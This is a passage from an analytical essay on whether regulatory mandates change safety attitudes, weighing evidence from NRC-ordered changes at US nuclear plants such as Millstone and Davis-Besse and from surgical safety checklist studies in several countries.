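
| | Licensed after the accident, group required | Licensed before the accident, group optional |
|---|---|---|
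| Rule-bound | Two plants copied the NRC's group exactly | Two added subcommittees to their part-time safety groups, and one added a single full-time post |
| Autonomous | Two were creating a larger safety department under a vice-president, and two put the five engineers into quality assurance | Two planned and partly staffed a new support group, and two set up a group like the NRC's |

Marcus counts nine autonomous plants in the text but eight in the tables. Eight must be right, because nine would bring the total to 14 instead of 13.

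The categories are a bigger problem, because a plant could count as autonomous without being enthusiastic. A plant with five engineers reporting outside the production chain counted as rule-bound if the NRC required them and autonomous if it didn't. Plants that put the engineers into quality assurance also counted as autonomous, although Marcus thought this altered what the NRC intended. Quality assurance staff traditionally policed existing procedures, whereas the new engineers were supposed to challenge them. The two plants that had planned a support group would staff it fully only if the NRC made such a group compulsory.

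Only six of the 13 plants were under the order. Four of them adapted it, and the other two provide the most striking evidence about attitudes.

### Offices in the parking lot

At the two plants that copied the requirement, the engineers worked in a temporary structure in the parking lot and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. Staff said that the group's role was unclear, didn't fit existing practices and probably wouldn't have much effect. The engineers made many recommendations. One plant manager pointed to a huge stack of them, then held a thumb and forefinger about a quarter of an inch apart to show how many the plant had acted on.

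The two older plants that had volunteered had a similarly structured group. Interviewees there said its members had years of operating experience, understood what was possible and could judge whether a problem was significant. They also said the plants accepted the group's recommendations and carried them out promptly.

Marcus attributes the contrast to how the group came about. In this account, giving up control to the NRC created resistance, while designing a response to suit the plant led to understanding and acceptance. Using Kelman's terms, Marcus argues that organisations need the freedom to design their own response if they are to go beyond compliance to internalisation.

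But the two plants that copied the requirement were also newly licensed, while the two that volunteered were older. Skilled people were scarce in the nuclear industry at the time, so a new plant may have had to hire whoever was available, while an established one could choose engineers the operators already knew. Operators might ignore an inexperienced outsider's advice even if they had asked for the group themselves. The plants may have used temporary offices because they had run out of space, though that wouldn't explain the visitors' badges or the stack of paper.

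The interviewees also had reasons to exaggerate. The NRC had arranged the visits and was studying whether to extend the requirement to every plant, so anyone who disliked the engineers had a good opportunity to call them useless. Managers who had chosen to set up a group, which could cost more than half a million dollars a year, had reason to say it was worth the money. Marcus does not report how many recommendations each plant received or adopted, which would have helped to check the interviewees' claims.

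Nobody measured attitudes before the requirement, so the interviews can't show whether it changed them. At the volunteer plants, managers set up the group because they already thought it necessary, so belief seems to have come before the change, at least among the managers who made the decision. At the plants that copied the requirement, the staff apparently had the new group without believing in it. But those plants had started operating only since the beginning of 1981, so the staff had worked alongside the engineers for less than two years when the researchers arrived, and might have come to value the group later.

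A fairer comparison would be between the two newly licensed plants that copied the order and the other four, which were under the same order but decided for themselves how to fit the engineers in. Self-determination theory predicts that this kind of control over the details makes people more willing to accept a requirement. If staff at those four plants thought better of the engineers, neither the plants' age nor the order itself could easily explain the difference, but Marcus doesn't report what they thought.

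### Vicious and beneficent cycles

Marcus also compared the plants' safety records, using the reports of unsafe events that plants must send to the NRC. A second paper on the same plants, *Responses to Externally Induced Innovation* (Marcus, 1988), adds figures for 1983.

| Average number of events per plant | Five rule-bound plants | Eight autonomous plants |
|---|---|---|
| All events, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
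| All events, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 |
| All events, 1983 | 98.6 | 56.0 |
| Events caused by human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 |
| Significant events, 1982 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

Marcus treated 1981 as the year before the new safety arrangements took effect and 1982 as the year after. On that reading, plants with a poor record tended to copy the rules and then had about three times as many human-error events as the others. Marcus calls this a vicious cycle. A plant with many unsafe events has little freedom, because its managers feel they must follow the rules to the letter and the NRC is less willing to approve exceptions. Following the rules to the letter also lets managers blame the NRC if something goes wrong. But staff do not commit themselves to an arrangement they had no part in designing, so the mistakes continue. In the beneficent cycle, a plant with a good record keeps its freedom, adapts the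 rules to its own needs and stays safe.

If this is right, the requirement helped least at the plants that most needed it, and exact compliance can be a warning sign. Marcus advises regulators to pay attention to companies that strictly obey the law.

### Did a poor record lead plants to copy the rules?

Marcus tested the first half of the cycle with a probit model, a type of regression for outcomes with two possible values. It estimated how the chance that a plant would be autonomous changed with the number of events in 1981. The estimate was −0.12, with a standard error of 0.08. That is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The model classified 11 of the 13 plants correctly, but guessing "autonomous" every time would have got eight right.

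The association is probably stronger than that estimate suggests. The model's standard errors are unreliable here because the two groups hardly overlap. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the 1981 averages, 92.6 and 49.4, about three times in a thousand, so rule-bound plants very likely had worse records that year.

It is less clear that the plants' records came before their choice to copy or adapt the requirement. The NRC issued it in September 1980, and Marcus's team examined the plants' written rules at the end of 1981. A new plant normally agrees these rules with the NRC before it starts up, so the six newly licensed plants may have largely made that choice before they had any events to report. Their "past record" also covered at most one year, when a new plant is likely to have start-up problems.

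Even if the poor record did come first, copying the rules might be weak evidence of managers' attitudes. Marcus suggests that the NRC was less likely to let a troubled plant depart from the standard text. If so, some managers may have copied the rules because the NRC would not accept anything else, whatever they thought of the engineers.

### Did copying the rules make plants less safe?

The human error figures look like the best evidence for the second half of the cycle. The difference between 34.0 and 11.1 is far too large to be due to chance, even with so few plants. It remained when Marcus adjusted for the total number of events in 1981 and, in separate calculations, for the plant's age and its owner's profits, size and debt.

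Marcus couldn't adjust for the number of human-error events in 1981, because the NRC changed its definition of them between 1981 and 1982. The rule-bound plants may already have had far more in 1981. In 1982 human error caused about 31% of events at rule-bound plants and 25% at autonomous ones. If the shares were the same in 1981, the rule-bound plants had about 29 human-error events each that year and the autonomous plants about 12. Most of the gap would then have existed before the new arrangements were supposed to make a difference.

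Comparable figures exist for all events, but they support the idea of a cycle only from 1981 to 1982. The gap between the two groups widened from 43 events to 64 in that period, as Marcus's theory predicts, but returned to 43 in 1983. From 1981 to 1983, the average rose by about six events in each group.

The second paper reaches a more favourable conclusion by using regression. After adjusting for events in 1981, Marcus estimates that a rule-bound plant had about 40 more events than an autonomous one in 1982 and about 42 more in 1983. Only the 1982 estimate is statistically significant. The 1983 estimate is nearly as large as the whole gap between the groups because the equation gives almost no weight to a plant's 1981 count. In effect, Marcus assumes that the rule-bound plants would have improved to the others' level if they had responded differently.

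Another explanation resembles the problem with imperfect questionnaires in lagged studies. One year's events only roughly indicate how well a plant is run. If badly run plants also tended to copy the rules, copying would help predict later events even if it did no harm. Marcus acknowledges in the second paper that the analysis does not establish causality and can't completely separate the effects of past performance from those of the response.

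Money might also explain both how the plants responded and their safety records. The owners of autonomous plants earned an average return of 13.3% on their shareholders' capital, compared with 11.5% for the owners of rule-bound plants. A richer company can more easily pay for good maintenance and a new safety department. Reactor type is a less likely explanation. Among eight large Westinghouse reactors of the same basic type, the four rule-bound plants averaged 112 events in 1982, while the four autonomous plants averaged 48.5.

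The event counts are also limited because plants report the events themselves, and some report more readily than others. A plant with conscientious staff could look worse than one where people keep quiet, just as a rise in Speak Up reports at Boeing could be good or bad news. Measures that depend less on willingness to report show much smaller differences between rule-bound and autonomous plants. Significant events, which involve serious failures in major safety systems, averaged 4.4 at rule-bound plants and 3.5 at autonomous ones. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), NRC staff rated management at 1.9 for rule-bound plants and 1.6 for autonomous ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, but 13 plants are too few to rule out a real difference.

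Marcus suggests that poorly performing plants would probably become safer with more autonomy. The study has almost no evidence on this, because nearly all the autonomous plants already had good records. When the second paper used events in 1981 to predict each plant's response, only one autonomous plant had a record that predicted a rule-bound response. A regulator would take a considerable risk by giving its worst plants more freedom based on that one case.

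### Later research on the cycles

Following the same plants for longer would have been difficult. After 1983 the NRC required plants to report only about a third as many events as before, and plants began to change their safety review arrangements, partly in response to an NRC-sponsored study.

Nichols, Marcus and colleagues (1992) returned to the subject with different measures in *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft report for the NRC on 58 plants in the second half of the 1980s. Past performance was the most consistent predictor of later performance, and they concluded that plants get drawn into self-reinforcing cycles of good or poor performance that they do not readily leave.

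However, the cycles in the draft report work differently from those in the 1988 papers. Poorly performing plants belonged to less profitable companies, received more citations for breaking rules and later had to spend more on operations and maintenance, which could reduce profits again. The statistical models support the claim that weak plants tend to stay weak, but they don't test Marcus's explanation for it because they don't include whether a plant copied the NRC's rules or adapted them.

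Weak plants tended to improve. According to the model for emergency shutdowns, a plant that had 20 to 25 shutdowns in 1985 and 1986 could expect seven or eight in the next two years, while a plant that started with very few could expect about three. The worst plants remained worse than the others, but most of the gap had closed. Some of that improvement would be expected after an unusually bad period, whatever managers or regulators did.

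Nichols and colleagues found that plants with more major violations in 1985 had fewer safety system failures in 1987 and 1988, after adjusting for earlier failures, finances and other factors. Each extra violation was associated with about 8% fewer failures. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside control only perpetuates poor performance. Nichols and colleagues suggest that citations alert plant staff to problems, which they then fix.

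The evidence that citing plants for violations reduces failures is mixed. Plants with more violations later exposed their workers to more radiation. An earlier report by Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants*, had linked violations to fewer emergency shutdowns, but the later models did not show that link. If citations do reduce failures, they could do so without changing what anyone believes, because a manager can repair a faulty pump just to avoid another citation.

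## Nuclear plants ordered to repair staff trust: Millstone and Davis-Besse

Years of NRC citations did not get managers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut to listen to their staff. From the late 1980s, people who raised safety concerns there suffered harassment and discrimination, and the NRC repeatedly penalised the owner, Northeast Utilities. According to Callan's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998), the company's own investigators described the problem in 1991 and a contractor described it again in 1995, but it continued.

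By the end of March 1996 the company had shut all three reactors, one for refuelling and two because of equipment problems. The NRC then required its permission for any restart. That October it also required Millstone to show that it had a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC had never set this condition before. Raising a concern is usually safety participation, which nobody can order, so the NRC instead ordered managers to make it safe for employees to raise concerns.

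### What managers had to do

The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) required managers to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and protecting the people who raised them, and to hire an independent overseer, which would stay until the NRC was satisfied. It left the details to the company. John Carroll and Sachi Hatakenaka note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis* that the NRC gave no guidance on how to create the environment it wanted. The order put severe pressure on the company but gave it a lot of freedom over method. Marcus's study of nuclear plants suggests that such freedom makes a requirement easier to accept.

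The company began by having a task force of employee volunteers design a new employee concerns programme. Some of the volunteers had suffered for speaking up. They argued so much that the company brought in two facilitators, but they finished in January 1997 with a list of more than 130 actions.

Under the new programme, a trained interviewer wrote down each employee's concern and checked the wording with them. If nobody could resolve it quickly, staff ranked it by importance and investigated, keeping the employee informed. The programme grew from three or four full-time people to about 25. A separate panel of employees monitored the programme, surveyed about 300 colleagues every three months and had to agree before a reactor could restart.

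Two disputes in the summer of 1997 led the company to add another safeguard, a board of senior managers to review every serious disciplinary action in advance. First, managers disciplined 20 people, including an outspoken critic of the plant's performance, over inaccurate training records, and colleagues suspected revenge. Then a contractor, with the approval of several layers of Millstone management, fired two workers who had raised safety concerns. The concerns programme investigated and found the firings unjustified, and the company reversed them.

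### What the overseer measured

The company hired Little Harbor Consultants as its overseer. To protect Little Harbor's independence, the contract barred it from working for Northeast Utilities for a year after the order ended, although the NRC later did not object to waiving the restriction.

Little Harbor listed 12 attributes of a strong safety culture and graded each on a five-step colour scale from red to green. Any attribute in the bottom two grades was unacceptable for restart. It based the grades on documents, observation and structured interviews with a cross-section of the workforce. Interviewers spoke to 239 people in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, and asked whether people would raise concerns and whether they trusted managers to deal with them.

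Most of these questions are about safety climate, not how much employees themselves value safety. The first interviews took place eight months after the order, so they could not show what staff had thought before it.

### An executive who was going through the motions

The clearest account of someone changing their beliefs comes from Mike Brothers, the vice-president for operations. In April 1997 the company put him in charge of improving the work environment. Brothers told Carroll and Hatakenaka that he was initially "going through the motions", because he did not believe anyone would harass a person for raising a safety concern. He changed his mind that summer when he heard the investigators explain what had happened to the two contractors.

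Brothers changed his behaviour first and his opinion afterwards. Running the required programme exposed him to evidence that he would otherwise probably have missed or dismissed, which doesn't look like the self-justification that Festinger described. Someone who only attended a course on retaliation might not have changed their mind.

Carroll and Hatakenaka report that taking part also made members of the employee panel more respectful of other views. Their account relies on 18 interviews with people who were mostly looking back on a success. Carroll had also served on a team that advised the company's trustees throughout the recovery. Brothers had little reason to invent his earlier scepticism, since it doesn't reflect well on him, but people who stayed sceptical would have been less likely to say so.

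### How the figures moved

Employees brought twice as many concerns to the company in 1997 as in 1996, while the number that reached the NRC hardly changed. The table uses Callan's figures from early 1998, when some cases were still open.

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 |
| Of these, found to be justified | 53 | 109 |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 |

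The increase could reflect encouragement as much as trust, since the new programme accepted less serious complaints and managers urged people to use it. But about 55% of concerns proved justified in both years, so the programme had not simply attracted frivolous ones. The share of reports made to the company is a better measure of trust than the total, because employees who distrust managers can go to the regulator instead. That share rose from 57% in 1996 to 73% in 1997, and to 82% in the first two months of 1998.

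The share of concerns that employees raised anonymously or confidentially also fell slightly. In an NRC hearing before the restart, the company said that it was 40% in 1997 and 36% so far in 1998. Requests for confidentiality rose again late in 1998, when managers were competing for a reduced number of jobs. Similar figures from Boeing would help to interpret the rise in its Speak Up reports.

One case provides some evidence of how the company treated concerns in practice. In December 1997 its internal oversight group formally warned that vibration might damage pipe joints in a safety system at Unit 3. The engineers disagreed, but the group pressed for more sensors. The test results led the engineers to discover that a calculation had considered movement in only one direction, and when workers took the pipes apart, they found damage inside. The company presented this to the NRC as proof that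 it now listened to its oversight group, but the engineers had also got the design wrong and taken months to accept the warning.

The NRC let Unit 3 restart in the summer of 1998. Survey answers remained favourable afterwards but did not improve:

| | Before Unit 3 restarted | Late 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who would raise a concern with their leaders | 95% | 89% |
| Leaders whom staff rated effective at resolving concerns | over 97% | 96.6% |
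| Users of the concerns programme who would use it again | 88% | about 83% |

The later figures come from the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight of Millstone Station's Employee Concerns* (1999). If the employee panel surveyed about 300 people each time, chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 95% to 89%. The comparison in the last row is less reliable because the two figures may come from different surveys. In a separate survey that December, 84.7% of respondents thought the site had a healthy environment for raising concerns.

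### Procedures, new managers or the threat of staying shut

Millstone got new procedures and new managers at nearly the same time as its regulator barred it from restarting. Any of these three changes could have restored trust.

Procedures alone were probably not enough. Millstone had a concerns programme before 1996, but employees saw it as a gimmick and many managers saw it as a legal defence fund for bad employees. The new programme had far more staff and, as the contractors' case showed, could overturn a decision that the head of the nuclear business had supported.

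That head was Bruce Kenyon, whom the company hired in September 1996. In his third week, Kenyon fired two of the three vice-presidents and demoted the other, apparently before the NRC issued its order. The company eventually replaced almost all its senior nuclear officers and about 40 managers in total.

On a scale from 1 to 8, the average staff rating of their leaders rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997, then only to 5.80 by November 1997. Most of the improvement came before the employee panel was fully working and before the disciplinary board existed. Leadership training had started only in May. This timing is rough evidence that the later procedures were not the main cause, although the new concerns programme had been running since February.

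The effects of the early procedures are harder to separate from those of the new managers. The ratings were themselves one of the new procedures, since managers with low scores had to follow an improvement plan and the company replaced many who failed to improve. New managers would also raise the average rating without anyone changing their mind, as staff turnover did in the hypothetical surgical department. But most of the site's roughly 300 leaders, including first-line supervisors, seem to have kept their jobs, so replacement may not explain the whole rise.

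The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reports that the NRC fined the owner a then-record $2.1 million, and that repair costs and lost revenue from the closed reactors nearly bankrupted it. This financial pressure explains why the company gave Kenyon so much authority and paid for so many investigators. It also makes the surveys harder to trust, because employees knew that the plant could not reopen until they said they felt free to speak, and their jobs depended on its reopening.

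If the threat had produced only compliance in Kelman's sense, the improvement should have faded once the threat was gone. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, told the NRC's commissioners that Millstone had sustained its progress over the previous seven months with little help from the overseer, though the programmes still had "some fragility". Diaz (1999), in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, agreed. But the threat remained during those months, because the order was still in force and Unit 2 was still waiting for permission to restart.

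The NRC lifted the order in early 1999. That July, Little Harbor found that some areas had improved, others had worsened, and managers had wanted to return to normal too soon. This may mean that outside pressure had sustained part of the improvement. But the company was also cutting its managers from about 126 to 58, which could have damaged trust even if the overseer had stayed.

During the January 1999 hearing, one commissioner asked whether the improvements depended on people or on processes. The company answered that it had both. Billie Garde, a lawyer on Little Harbor's team, said that an NRC mandate could not rebuild trust and that only the company's performance over time would. The evidence from Millstone is consistent with her view. The order forced managers to act, and staff then judged them by cases such as the two firings.

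### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, in Ohio, went through a similar process a few years later. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in one part of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure coolant. The owner, FirstEnergy, concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety. It replaced senior managers, retrained staff and surveyed them about safety. The NRC kept the plant shut until March 2004 and then required annual independent assessments for five years.

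No matching survey figures from before and after the restart were found, so it is unclear whether staff attitudes improved. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* gives results from one survey, whose date is unclear. 70% of the workforce felt free to raise concerns with management, and 67% believed that management wanted to hear them. About one in five thought management tolerated retaliation.

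Even a full set of results would not separate the effects of the new procedures, the new managers and the shutdown, because FirstEnergy introduced the procedures and managers while its plant was shut. Surveys about speaking up also have a limit, because staff can be willing to report a problem and still come to regard it as normal. At Davis-Besse, staff had recorded boric acid deposits on the lid well before 2002, and managers left them there.

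### Culture scores and plant performance

The NRC's approach assumes that plants with a better safety culture are safer. Morrow, Koves and Barnes tested this in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (2014). They compared each site's scores on a 2010 survey with its safety performance that year and the next. The survey covered nearly 2,900 people at 63 sites, almost every nuclear plant site in the country.

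Sites with better scores tended to perform better in the same year. The links with the following year's performance were weaker and varied with the aspect of culture and the measure of performance. With only 63 sites, a correlation has to exceed about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed modest effects.

As with other surveys of climate and accidents, the same-year results don't show whether the low culture scores or the plants' problems came first. They support using culture scores to help identify troubled plants more than they support the idea that raising the scores would make a plant safer. The survey also measured culture only once, so it can't show what happens when a regulator orders a plant to improve.

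### Whether a regulator should require culture

The NRC has generally been more cautious than it was at Millstone. In NRC (1997), its staff described standard measures for plants where people were afraid to speak up, such as ordering independent surveys or an oversight group. Its 2005 guidance on the subject required no specific action. In its 2011 policy statement on safety culture, the NRC went further in one respect, saying it expects everyone it regulates to maintain a positive safety culture. The statement lists nine traits, including a questioning attitude and an environment where people can raise concerns. But it only sets expectations, so a plant that lacks one of the traits is not breaking a regulation.

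Millstone is a good argument for paying attention to culture. William Travers, who had overseen the plant's recovery for the NRC, told the agency's hearing that safety culture was the most important cause of the plant's problems. Inspectors had penalised individual acts of retaliation for years, but new ones kept occurring.

Gudela Grote and Johannes Weichbrodt argue the opposite in a 2013 book chapter, *Why regulators should stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead*. They say that culture consists largely of assumptions people take for granted, which a regulator cannot change directly, and that trying to change them can weaken a company's sense that safety is its own responsibility. They want regulators to concentrate on rules, including how a company writes and revises them and how much say its staff have. Rules shape daily routines, which can gradually change the culture.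 The same objection applies to the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, which includes a measure on risk culture.

The Millstone order falls between these positions. Most of its requirements could be checked, such as a written plan and an approved overseer, and employees designed much of the plan themselves, as Grote and Weichbrodt would recommend. But the NRC judged the result partly by what staff said they felt, which gave managers and employees a reason to produce the answers the agency wanted. Some commissioners thought the agency had overreacted. Some managers told Carroll and Hatakenaka that they had become afraid to discipline anyone. The disciplinary board handled more than 734 cases in 1998.

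A regulator may also struggle to meet its own standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared the Davis-Besse survey with a survey of NRC staff and found similar results. Among the NRC staff, 69% were willing to use the agency's formal procedures for dissent, and 61% believed that management wanted to hear the truth. The two surveys asked different questions, so the match is only approximate.

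## Surgical checklists: volunteered, randomised and mandated

The NRC wrote the Millstone order for a single company, so nobody knows how other plants would have responded. Surgery allows a better comparison, because thousands of hospitals have adopted the same short procedure, the WHO's surgical safety checklist, under very different conditions. Some volunteered to try it. Two Norwegian hospitals let researchers randomise when each department would start. In England and Ontario, the authorities put pressure on every hospital at the same time.

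These differences don't isolate the effect of compulsion, because hospitals that volunteered often also received more training and attention from researchers. But several research teams surveyed theatre staff before and after their hospitals introduced the checklist.

### The three pauses

The WHO's version of the checklist has 19 items, divided among three pauses, and takes about three minutes in all. During the "sign in", before the patient receives an anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, check that someone has marked the right body part, and make sure that a blood-oxygen monitor is working. The pause before the first incision, the "time out", comes second. During the "sign out", before the patient leaves the theatre, staff count the sponges and instruments and check the labels on any tissue samples.

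### Eight hospitals that volunteered

The WHO first tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania, India and the United States. All had volunteered, and their leaders were already committed to improving safety. One was the London hospital where some consultant surgeons were unenthusiastic. Across all eight, complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%.

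The researchers also gave staff in the study theatres six questions from the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, before the checklist was introduced and again at the end of the study. The average score rose from 3.91 to 4.01 out of 5, equivalent to one respondent in ten moving up a point on every question. Five of the questions were about the workplace, and the sixth was about whether briefing staff before an operation is important for patient safety. Agreement that it is important rose significantly, which is some sign that beliefs changed as well as the workplace climate. But the survey was anonymous, and the 257 people who answered at the end were not necessarily among the 281 who answered at the start.

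After using the checklist, 93% of respondents said they would want it used if they were having an operation. Only 79% thought it helped prevent errors, so some evidently wanted it despite doubting that it did much. The researchers asked these questions only after staff had used the checklist, so they could not tell how many would have given the same answers beforehand.

Among the seven of eight sites that returned surveys, those where attitudes improved more also had larger falls in complications, with a correlation of 0.71. The researchers report a 4% chance of a correlation this strong, in either direction, if there were no real link, but standard tables for seven cases give about 9%. Even if the link is real, it could have several explanations. Teams that talked more openly may have made fewer mistakes. Staff may have thought more highly of their workplace because they noticed their patients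 doing better, which would be behaviour-first change. Or an energetic head of surgery may have improved both attitudes and complication rates. The researchers declined to say which caused which.

### Drawing lots in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a stronger test of whether the checklist protects patients, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Five surgical specialties took part, three at a large teaching hospital in Bergen and two at a smaller hospital. After three months of normal work, the specialties started using the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, in an order the researchers drew by lot. If surgery had been getting safer that year anyway, the specialties still waiting for the checklist should have improved too. However, all five had agreed to take part, so the trial does not show how unwilling departments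 would have responded.

Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%, but the second figure covers only operations in which staff completed all three parts of the checklist, about three-quarters of those after the start date. Across all operations after that date, the rate was 12.4%, which implies a rate of about 15% where staff skipped some or all of the checklist. That is still well below 19.9%, so something besides the completed checklist probably contributed to the fall. The mix of patients may have contributed, because orthopaedic operations, which have relatively few complications, made up a much larger share after the start date. When Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the type of surgery, the patients' health and several other factors, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist as with a complete one.

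The same group surveyed the Bergen theatre staff just before the trial in 2009 and again in 2010. *Impact of the World Health Organization’s Surgical Safety Checklist on safety culture* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2013) found that the checklist had "rather limited impact". In the departments that had adopted it, only how often staff reported incidents and whether there were enough staff changed significantly, and it is not obvious how a checklist could affect staffing. Those departments had already given better answers than the others before the checklist was introduced, so a survey taken only in 2010 would have overstated its effect.

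If both results are right, the checklist made patients safer within months but didn't much change what staff thought of their workplace. That could satisfy a regulator who only wants fewer complications. The survey doesn't show whether staff came to believe in the checklist, because its questions were about the hospital rather than the checklist's pauses.

Haugen and colleagues had noticed theatre teams pausing, introducing themselves and holding briefings, and suggested that such changes in behaviour might precede deeper changes in culture. A third survey in 2017 made it possible to test this prediction.

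### Bergen in 2017

By then the checklist was routine. Theatre nurses recorded its full use in 88% of more than 30,000 operations, compared with 75% in the first three specialties in 2009 and 2010. *Impact of the Norwegian National Patient Safety Program* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2020) found that eight of the survey's 12 measures had improved since 2009 and none had significantly worsened.

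| Average on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2009, no checklist | 2010, no checklist yet | 2010, using checklist | 2017, using checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers support patient safety | 2.82 | 2.95 | 2.92 | 3.15 |
| Teamwork across units | 3.07 | 3.14 | 3.04 | 3.20 |
| Teamwork within the unit | 3.61 | 3.55 | 3.73 | 3.80 |
| Continuous improvement | 3.33 | 3.36 | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Open communication | 3.60 | 3.61 | 3.63 | 3.68 |

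The timing is consistent with a change in behaviour leading to a change in culture, because culture hardly moved when staff began using the checklist but was better seven years later. The results for individual measures fit this explanation less well. Compared with the staff who were already using the checklist in 2010, those surveyed in 2017 gave significantly higher scores on only two measures, support from hospital managers and teamwork across units. The increases for support from unit managers and feedback about errors narrowly missed significance. Three of these four measures are largely about what managers do. Teamwork within the unit and open communication, which staff are supposed to practise several times a day during the checklist's pauses, rose by less than 0.1 points.

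The scores for hospital managers are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the checklist changed the culture, because between 2009 and 2010 they rose about as much among staff who did not yet have the checklist as among those who did.

Norway's national patient safety campaign, which began in 2011 and became a longer programme in 2014, is a more obvious explanation. It covered problems including falls, infections and strokes, and it trained managers to lead safety work. At the Bergen hospital, the chief executive gave theatre managers figures on checklist use, which they passed on to their staff. Funding bodies also paid more to hospitals that scored well on selected quality indicators. Whatever staff thought of the pauses, they would have had good reason to think that managers cared more about safety, as staff at the FAA's warehouse did in the 1990s.

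The programme also promoted the checklist, so the Bergen figures can't separate their effects. The checklist might have fallen out of use without the programme, or the programme might have worked partly by making staff use the checklist. A hospital with the checklist but no programme would have helped to settle this, but the campaign was national.

A change in who answered could also have contributed. The response rate fell from 61% in 2009 to 51% in 2010 and 46% in 2017, and because the surveys were anonymous, turnover may account for some of the improvement. Surgeons made up 36% of respondents in 2009 but only 18% in 2017. Their smaller share probably did not raise the scores, since doctors often rate teamwork more highly than nurses do. The gap was ten points out of 100 at a Swedish hospital that used a similar questionnaire. If it was the same in Bergen, having fewer doctors among the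 respondents would have lowered the average slightly. The bigger problem is that only 50 surgeons answered in Bergen in 2017, so the survey gives little information about the group that had the most doubts in the London pilot.

If using the checklist improved the culture, culture scores should also be clearly better where staff use it more. Haugen and colleagues found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.21, so differences in use accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in any score. The correlations may be low partly because nurses recorded checklist use themselves, and errors in their records would weaken any correlation. Use also varied little, since nearly nine in ten operations counted as complete. The weak correlations don't disprove behaviour-first change, but they leave the order of events as almost the only evidence for it in Bergen.

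### Ontario's public reporting rule

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish the share of operations in which they used a surgical checklist. The ministry required only reporting, but few hospitals would want to publish a low figure. More than a third of the hospitals later studied began using a checklist in April 2010, the first month covered by the province's figures. In January 2011 the national accreditation body made checklists a required practice.

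*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations performed at 101 hospitals in the months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Reported use was 92% in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% after that. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

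With so many operations, the study could easily have detected a halving of deaths like the one in the WHO's pilot. It could not rule out a smaller benefit, because its margin of error includes a reduction in the odds of death of up to a fifth. The 18% fall in deaths at US veterans' hospitals, which had combined the checklist with team training, is within that range. Ontario did not require formal team training, although nearly all its hospitals ran some kind of educational programme.

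The result started an argument about whether Ontario's surgical teams had really used the checklist. Bryce Taylor, a surgeon who had helped run the Toronto part of the WHO's pilot, and three co-authors criticised the study in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* They pointed out that nobody audited the hospitals' figures. At Urbach's own institution, where Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief, colleagues had to keep reminding some surgeons to go through the checklist thoughtfully instead of dismissing it. The critics also thought that the study was done too soon, and that its many low-risk day operations could have hidden a benefit for sicker patients. The last point is weak, because Urbach and colleagues had analysed emergency patients and inpatients separately and found no significant fall in deaths in either group.

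Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, replied that hardly any of their critics had considered that the checklist might not be very effective. Canadian hospitals had required some of its steps, such as marking the site of the operation, long before it existed. Earlier studies may also have exaggerated its benefits by counting only operations with a completed checklist. Staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so operations with a completed checklist would have fewer deaths even if it had no effect. The Norwegian trial, published later, has a version of this problem but still found fewer complications when it counted every operation. That makes it hard to argue that the checklist does nothing, and more plausible that it did less in Ontario than elsewhere.

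The reported figures can't settle the matter because they show whether teams paused but little about how closely they followed the checklist. In each Ontario operation, a coordinator, often a nurse in the theatre, decides whether the team used the checklist, and the hospital publishes the percentage. In the filmed Copenhagen operations, every team paused but staff completed under half of the items. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations, according to Urbach and colleagues. Ontario teams could be following the checklist as poorly as those in Copenhagen or the Dutch hospital, despite the reported 98%.

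Some critics said that Ontario's teams had adopted the checklist grudgingly, but the study did not measure attitudes. Its nearest proxy was the date each hospital started using the checklist, on the assumption that early adopters were more enthusiastic. Patients at the early hospitals did no better than those at the late ones. But the start date is a poor measure of surgeons' attitudes, because it may reflect an administrator's enthusiasm more than theirs. Ontario shows that a reporting requirement can produce nearly perfect compliance on paper within months. It is not known whether staff came to believe in the checklist, resented it or never gave it much thought.

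### Two hospitals and one questionnaire

Studies in Plymouth, England, and Gothenburg, Sweden, did measure attitudes, using versions of the same questionnaire. *Safety culture and the 5 steps to safer surgery*, by Hill, Roberts and colleagues, reports a survey of staff in four orthopaedic theatres in Plymouth in 2009, just before the hospital introduced the checklist, and again a year later. The national order required the hospital to adopt the checklist, and the hospital also added a team briefing before each day's operations and a debriefing afterwards.

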